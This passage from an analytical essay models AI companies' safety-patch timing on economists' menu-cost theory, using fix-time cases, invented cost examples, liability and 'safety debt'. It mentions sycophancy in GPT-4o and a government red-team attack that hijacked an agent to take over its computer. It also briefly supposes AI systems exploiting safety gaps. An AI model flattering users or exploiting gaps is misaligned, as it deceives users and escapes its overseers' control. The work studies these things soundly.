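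A third possibility is that the main model needed its own round of training and tests. The August update raises the same question, since OpenAI left the July versions of GPT-5.6 in its coding and workplace products. If a company pays K for each model it patches, its costs resemble those in Alvarez and Lippi's data, where American firms paid more when they changed more prices. The company would then have a reason to patch its most widely used model first and leave the others until their next upgrade.

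### How long fixes take

Companies rarely publish how long they take to fix a weakness after learning of it. The table lists the cases with usable dates, including Anthropic's correction of Fable 5. The times are not directly comparable because they start and end at different points.

| Case | What the company changed | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Not published | Report to fix | Within one business day |
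| Security flaw in a ChatGPT feature, August 2025 | Not published | Report to fix | Within two weeks |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o, April 2025 | System prompt, then the whole model | Full release to complete reversal | About four days |
| Offensive posts by Grok, July 2025 | Instructions and code | Faulty update to shutdown on X | 16 hours |
| Cybersecurity bypass in Fable 5, June 2026 | Classifier | Export controls to relaunch | 19 days |
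| Responses to people in distress, 2025 | Model | Old version to new version | 49 days |

The one-day fix followed a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's testers combined the two flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. A fault this serious would justify an immediate fix under almost any model of patching. The two-week case comes from Aurascape, the security company that found the flaw. OpenAI confirmed Aurascape's report the same day.

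The cases roughly match the prediction that companies patch outer layers sooner than weights. But retraining a model also takes longer than editing a prompt, so the same pattern would appear even if K were zero. No company in these cases published the date when it had a working fix. The sample is also biased towards fast fixes, because a company or security firm is more likely to publicise a flaw that took a day to correct than one that took a year.

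The UK's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI more continuously. From May to August 2025, it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses by changing the product's software, others by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by retraining classifiers. The institute then attacked the system again.

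The weekly rounds suggest that K was low, but conditions were unusually favourable. The institute did much of the re-testing itself, and it often worked on prototypes, which OpenAI could change without disturbing customers. The launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

For some weaknesses, a fix removes only one attack among many. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attackers that search for ways to mislead the company's browsing agent, so that staff can patch the weaknesses before criminals find them. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of chip time on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks. At the $2.50 an hour used earlier, that would cost about $1.75 million, although the search served the whole release rather than a single patch. A system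 with this kind of weakness can remain vulnerable for years even if the company ships every patch the day it is ready.

A delay caused by fear of blocking harmless requests can also look like one caused by testing. Anthropic's staff took several weeks to make Fable 5's biology classifier less strict while checking that it still caught harmful material. A company making a classifier stricter would have to check that it still allowed harmless requests, and would probably call that work testing. Part of the work is a fixed cost, but part is a search for a version that customers will accept, which takes longer when harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart.

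No AI developer appears to have publicly named re-testing as the reason it held back a finished safety patch. The closest statement comes from Swanda and colleagues on Cisco's guardrail team, who call the tests of their detection models "lengthy, expensive, and extensive" and say that without Cisco's side-by-side platform, these tests would block even urgent software corrections. This confirms that re-testing can hold up a finished fix, but Cisco doesn't report how long any fix waited before the platform existed.

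## Where the comparison fails: safety benefits are not revenue

A restaurant earns more money when it corrects its prices, but a company that patches its chatbot mostly spares other people harm, including some who have never used it. In the fixed-cost model, a company gains something from every patch and waits only because a release is expensive. A company that gains nothing from a patch may leave a weakness open even when re-testing is free.

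### Two gaps between private and social gain

Mankiw's result also depends on a gap between private and social gain, so such a gap does not by itself undermine the comparison. In *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, a firm leaves its price too high because it ignores what its customers would gain from a lower one. An AI company makes much the same calculation when it ignores the people its chatbot harms.

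But the gap has a different source. In Mankiw's model, it comes from monopoly pricing and is smaller where competition keeps prices close to cost. The victims of an AI system's safety weakness may not be customers. For example, a person harmed by a fake intimate image of them may never have dealt with the company whose model produced it. Competition can make things worse for such victims. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind rivals that put speed first. Companies also have less reason to prevent harm that is thinly spread, delayed or hard to trace.

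In Mankiw's model, society's gain from a price correction also shrinks relative to the firm's as the pricing error grows. At an elasticity of ten, society gains 23 times as much as the firm after a 1% fall in demand, but only about 3.6 times as much after a 10% fall. A firm whose price is badly wrong therefore has a strong reason of its own to correct it. The ratio does not shrink in this way as unpatched weaknesses accumulate in an AI system. If each weakness costs the company $4,000 a week and society $100,000, society's loss is 25 times the company's whether there is one weakness or twenty.

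A company may do too little about safety even when all the victims are paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies bear the cost of the chatbot's mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer model, but the provider may recover only part of that extra value. If a patch saves the agencies $10,000 a week and the provider recovers half of that in fees, the provider will weigh only $5,000 a week against the cost of the release.

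Competition among the agencies themselves has a better effect. Tsoy finds that it generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profit. Whether competition helps or hurts safety probably depends on who loses business after an accident.

### The ten-week schedule again

In the earlier invented example, a release cost $400,000, two weaknesses arrived each week, and the company minimized its costs by patching every 10 weeks. Suppose each open weakness costs society $100,000 a week, including the $4,000 it costs the company. The best interval for society is then √(2 × 400,000 / (2 × 100,000)), or 2 weeks. The table shows each schedule's average weekly cost.

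| | Every 10 weeks | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Company's loss from open weaknesses | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Other people's loss | $960,000 | $192,000 |
| Total | $1,040,000 | $400,000 |

Moving to the shorter interval would cost the company an extra $128,000 a week and save everyone else $768,000, so a company that counts only its own costs would not do it.

The company waits five times as long between patches as is best for society, because society's loss is 25 times the company's and the intervals differ by the square root of that ratio. K doesn't affect how many times longer the company waits. If K fell to $25,000, the company would patch every two and a half weeks, and the best interval for society would be half a week.

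Even so, the cheaper release would cut the total cost to society from $1.04 million a week to $260,000, which is less than the $400,000 it would be if the company had perfect incentives and the old K. Cheaper re-testing can therefore be worth more than better incentives, even where bad incentives explain most of the excess delay. This holds only if the company gains something from each patch.

### Patches that lose customers

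In Mankiw's model the new price is by definition the most profitable one, so correcting the old price always brings the firm some profit before it pays the menu cost. A safety patch may lose money even before the cost of re-testing. Suppose the new classifier for tracking requests saves the chatbot company $4,000 a week but blocks so many drama students that it loses $5,000 a week in subscriptions. The patch then costs the company $1,000 a week, and twenty like it would cost $20,000 a week. The company would have no financial reason to release such patches, however many accumulated and even if re-testing were free.

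Even a weak incentive, unlike a negative one, would eventually lead the company to release a patch. If each weakness cost the company only $40 a week, the formula would still give a release every 100 weeks.

There is some evidence that strict safeguards lose companies business. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened some of its safeguards after customers raised concerns about refusals. With the September versions of its models, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% (second place) to 56% (94th place) when its safeguards diverted questions. A customer choosing from the top of that ranking would have missed the model, although a poor ranking isn't the same as lost revenue.

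Companies don't always give way to customers, though. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" against cyberattacks because the model was more capable, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. OpenAI warned before Astra's broad release that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. They may have feared the cost of an incident, or they may care about preventing harm for its own sake. One can include either motive in *h*, the weekly cost of a weakness to the company, but then an outsider can no longer estimate *h* from sales and complaints.

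### Lawsuits, reputation and regulators

Liability makes a company pay for harm to other people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against OpenAI over two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, had guardrails that users can easily get around, and released new models without enough safety testing. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

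Courts may reject these claims, but if the states win, it will become more expensive to leave a known weakness open or to skip a test. In some cases the person at risk had no dealings with the company. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT drew up a plan to help a woman in North Carolina murder her husband.

Even partial liability can remove most of the avoidable loss. Suppose the company in the example had to pay for a tenth of the harm to others. Each weakness would cost it $13,600 a week, and it would patch about every five and a half weeks. The total cost to society would fall from $1.04 million a week to about $616,000, which removes two-thirds of the avoidable loss. If the company paid for a quarter of the harm, it would patch about every four weeks, and 87% of the avoidable loss would disappear. The first few cuts in the interval bring most of the benefit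 because the company starts so far from the best interval.

This works only for harm that victims can trace to the company. It may also discourage companies from looking for weaknesses, because a company can't have ignored a weakness it never found.

Concern for reputation pushes a company to act fastest when users notice the problem themselves. Anthropic responded quickly to complaints about its hidden limits on help with AI development. It kept the limits but decided to make them visible to users, and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". By contrast, a stalking victim may never learn that a chatbot helped the stalker, and so may never complain. Users are probably more likely to complain about a safeguard that blocks them than about a missing one that would have protected a stranger, so their pressure may favour looser safeguards.

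Governments can impose much larger costs. Anthropic lost the use of Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's power to shut the company down as a problem for its planned share sale. No company would hold back a finished patch to save $25,000 if it expected the government to respond that way, but governments notice few weaknesses.

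A minimum safety standard would apply more evenly. In Tsoy's model, such a standard increases investment in safety, but a strict one reduces profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which a weak standard can reduce safety. The results differ because the models treat costs, competition and bargaining differently, so the effect of a weak standard can't be predicted from theory alone.

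### Rare disasters and slow attackers

The formula treats harm as a steady loss. Suppose instead that each open weakness has a one-in-10,000 chance each week of enabling a disaster that costs $1 billion. The expected harm from each weakness is still $100,000 a week. On the ten-week schedule, ten weaknesses are open on average, so a disaster happens about once in 19 years. The company has a 95% chance of seeing none in any year, and its managers could easily conclude that the schedule is safe. A firm with a wrong price, by contrast, sees its sales suffer within months.

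Nobody can estimate the probability of harm from so few events, and a defender of the menu-cost model would need that probability to put expected harm into the formula, as an insurer would. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only lower-impact errors, which become predictably less frequent as a company collects more safety data.

Liability also has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a weakness has a one-in-a-million chance each week of causing $2 trillion of harm, society's expected loss is $2 million a week, but a company worth $200 billion can expect to lose at most $200,000 a week. Insurance may not cover the difference. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk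 factors include human extinction*).

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing gives little space to the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so its length is poor evidence of the company's priorities. But the law requires Anthropic to describe its private losses in detail, and there is no equally thorough account of the social losses.

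Attackers cause a different problem. A wrong price loses a little money every day, while a weakness may cost nothing until criminals find it. Suppose the chance that they find a given weakness is λ per week, that it then costs the company ℓ per week, and that the company can't tell which ones they have found. The expected loss from a weakness that waits t weeks is then roughly ℓλt²/2. If *a* new weaknesses arrive each week and the company releases every T weeks, the losses in one interval add up to aℓλT³/6. The average cost per week is

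K/T + aℓλT²/6

which is lowest when

T = (3K/(aℓλ))^(1/3)

If two new weaknesses appear each week, and each has a 1% weekly chance of being discovered and causes a loss of $60,000 a week afterwards, a K of $400,000 again gives an interval of 10 weeks. Cutting K to $50,000 shortens the interval to 5 weeks, compared with three and a half under the original formula. Cheaper testing may therefore reduce delay only modestly, even when K is the only reason for the delay.

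### What a test is worth

Reprinting a menu teaches a restaurant nothing, whereas re-testing can stop a bad patch, so part of the cost of re-testing pays for information that the company needs anyway. Han, Jung and Lee point out in *SURE* that an update can improve a system's overall safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. They propose running the old and new versions on the same fixed set of prompts, grading the answers by a stated rule, and comparing the results prompt by prompt. The company would then release the update, block it or escalate the decision.

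Suppose a new version corrects 40 failures in 1,000 prompts and brings back 8 old ones. The overall score improves by 3.2 percentage points, and a company that looked only at the score would release the update. The paired comparison identifies the 8 failures, one of which may be the most serious.

Economic models in which information is costly are closer to this than the basic menu-cost model is. *Inattentive Producers* (Reis, 2006) describes producers who must pay to acquire and process news about their markets, so they rationally ignore it most of the time and update their plans only occasionally. *Optimal Price Setting With Observation and Menu Costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2011) combines information and menu costs, so a firm pays one fixed sum to find out how wrong its price is and another to change it.

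The firm changes its price only if a review finds a large enough error. After a smaller error, it keeps the price but reviews it again sooner than if it had found no error. For a small fixed cost and no inflation, the next review comes (x/s)² years sooner, where x is the error and s is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the best price. If s is 15%, a firm that finds an error of 5% should review its price about 40 days sooner.

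Researchers can use this model to work out whether the cost of reviewing prices or the cost of changing them matters more. Alvarez and colleagues show that the number of reviews per price change depends only on the ratio of these two costs. A firm that pays only to review changes its price at every review, while a firm that pays only to change its price reviews constantly but rarely changes it. Surveys in Europe found that firms review their prices more often than they change them, which suggests that both costs matter.

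One could make a similar calculation from an AI company's records of its searches and patches. If the company searches for jailbreaks every day but patches four times a year, releases are probably expensive, while if it patches after every search, searching probably is. The comparison is imperfect because a price review shows exactly how far off the price is, whereas a round of safety tests can miss a weakness entirely. An AI company also tests twice, once to find the weakness and again to check the patch.

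### Releasing a patch without the test

A restaurant has to put a new price on the menu before charging it, but an AI company can put a new classifier into service without testing it. Of the three parts of K, only redeployment is unavoidable, and the changes to Grok's prompt showed that it can take very little effort.

Some of the costs of changing a price are optional too. The manufacturer that Zbaracki and colleagues studied could have set its prices without months of research, and presumably paid for the research because a badly chosen price is expensive. A voluntary cost can delay a change as much as a compulsory one if the firm pays it. But an AI company's option to skip re-testing limits how long it will delay a patch.

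Suppose, as before, that a new patch has an 18% chance of a fault that costs the company $100,000. Assume also that testing catches every fault and that the only cost of releasing an untested patch is the risk of a fault. Releasing two untested patches a week then costs the company an average of $36,000 a week in damage, and no weakness stays open. If K is $25,000, testing in batches costs $20,000 a week, so the company tests. If K is $400,000, testing in batches costs $80,000 a week, so the company ships each patch immediately without testing.

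The two choices cost the same when K is $81,000, where the company would release every four and a half weeks. In this example, a higher K would not lengthen the interval further, because the company would stop testing. A very high re-testing cost may therefore lead to bad patches with hardly any delay.

Skipping the test can be better for the public if a faulty patch does little enough damage. If a faulty patch does $1 million of damage to society as a whole, untested patches cost society $360,000 a week, compared with $1.04 million under the ten-week schedule. If it does $5 million of damage, untested patches cost $1.8 million a week.

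Outsiders would rarely notice, because they can't link a published safety test to the running system. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* documents this problem. The lawsuits against OpenAI could change this if they bring internal test records into court.

### Untested changes as a debt

Software engineers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that save time now but cause extra work later. *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, extends the idea to AI safety, defining safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one it needs.

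The paper gives four reasons why this debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt: a system's abilities and uses change unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, the harm falls largely on third parties, and attackers or the AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps.

Under a menu cost, the company holds its changes and then releases them all together, paying the fixed cost once, so waiting reduces the cost per patch. Safety debt builds up while the company keeps making changes, and waiting makes the eventual repair more expensive. For example, suppose any two untested changes have a one-in-1,000 chance of interfering with each other. Five changes form 10 pairs, and the chance of at least one conflict is about 1%. That chance rises to 17% with twenty changes, which form 190 pairs, and to 54% with forty, which form 780.

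Safety debt fits some of the evidence better than a menu cost does. Grok's operators changed its instructions often and with little review, and old instructions later came back through other code. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o combined changes that had each looked harmless on their own. OpenAI did test the combination, but it lacked the right test.

Both accounts can also be true of the same company. When a company adds filters because changing the weights costs more, the filters are quick patches, and the model's uncorrected behaviour is the debt. *Position* warns about safety measures like these, which do not scale to more advanced models.

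Safety debt is much less precise, though, as an explanation of timing. The paper argues that the debt is accumulating rapidly, but the concept includes no formula for when a company will repay it. The word "debt" can also mislead, because a borrower normally has to repay a lender, while a company may never have to repay safety debt if most of the harm falls on strangers who can't collect.

### If re-testing became cheap

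The best way to separate these explanations is to see what happens when K, the fixed cost of re-testing, falls sharply and nothing else changes. If that cost is holding patches back, companies should release finished patches sooner. If companies have no private reason to patch, cheaper tests should make little difference.

The test of the second prediction can only identify companies that gain nothing from patching, or so little that managers never consider it. In the formula, the interval is proportional to the square root of K for any positive *h*, so when K falls, a company with a weak incentive speeds up by the same percentage as one with a strong incentive. To measure a weak but positive incentive, researchers would need *h* to change while K stayed the same, for example after a court ruling that made companies liable for known weaknesses.

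The table gives the predictions if K for one type of classifier falls to a quarter of its previous level. The predictions for the company that skips tests assume that the fall is large enough to make testing worthwhile.

| Explanation | Wait for a finished patch | Fixes per release | Faulty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost holds patches back | About half as long | About half as many | Little change |
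| Company gains nothing from patching | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Company was skipping the tests | Slightly longer | Slightly more | Fewer |

Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers may offer a suitable case. If the search reduces the work of re-testing those classifiers while the cybersecurity classifiers still need more expert time, researchers could compare how long fixes to each wait for release, before and after the search was introduced. They would need the date each fix was ready, which only Anthropic has.

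Comparing changes that loosen a safeguard with changes that tighten it is another test, and it doesn't need K to change. Anthropic's August update loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, and making the same classifier stricter would presumably require similar tests. If a company regularly released finished loosening changes within days but held finished tightening changes for weeks, the fixed cost could not explain the difference. A single update cannot show such a pattern, and the company may reasonably check the two kinds of change for different faults.

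Researchers could also misread the effect of the automated search, because it may find weaknesses faster as well as make tests cheaper. Under the fixed-cost model, both effects lead to more frequent releases, so researchers can't distinguish them by the interval between releases alone. They can use the number of fixes in each release, which should fall if tests become cheaper and rise if discovery becomes faster.
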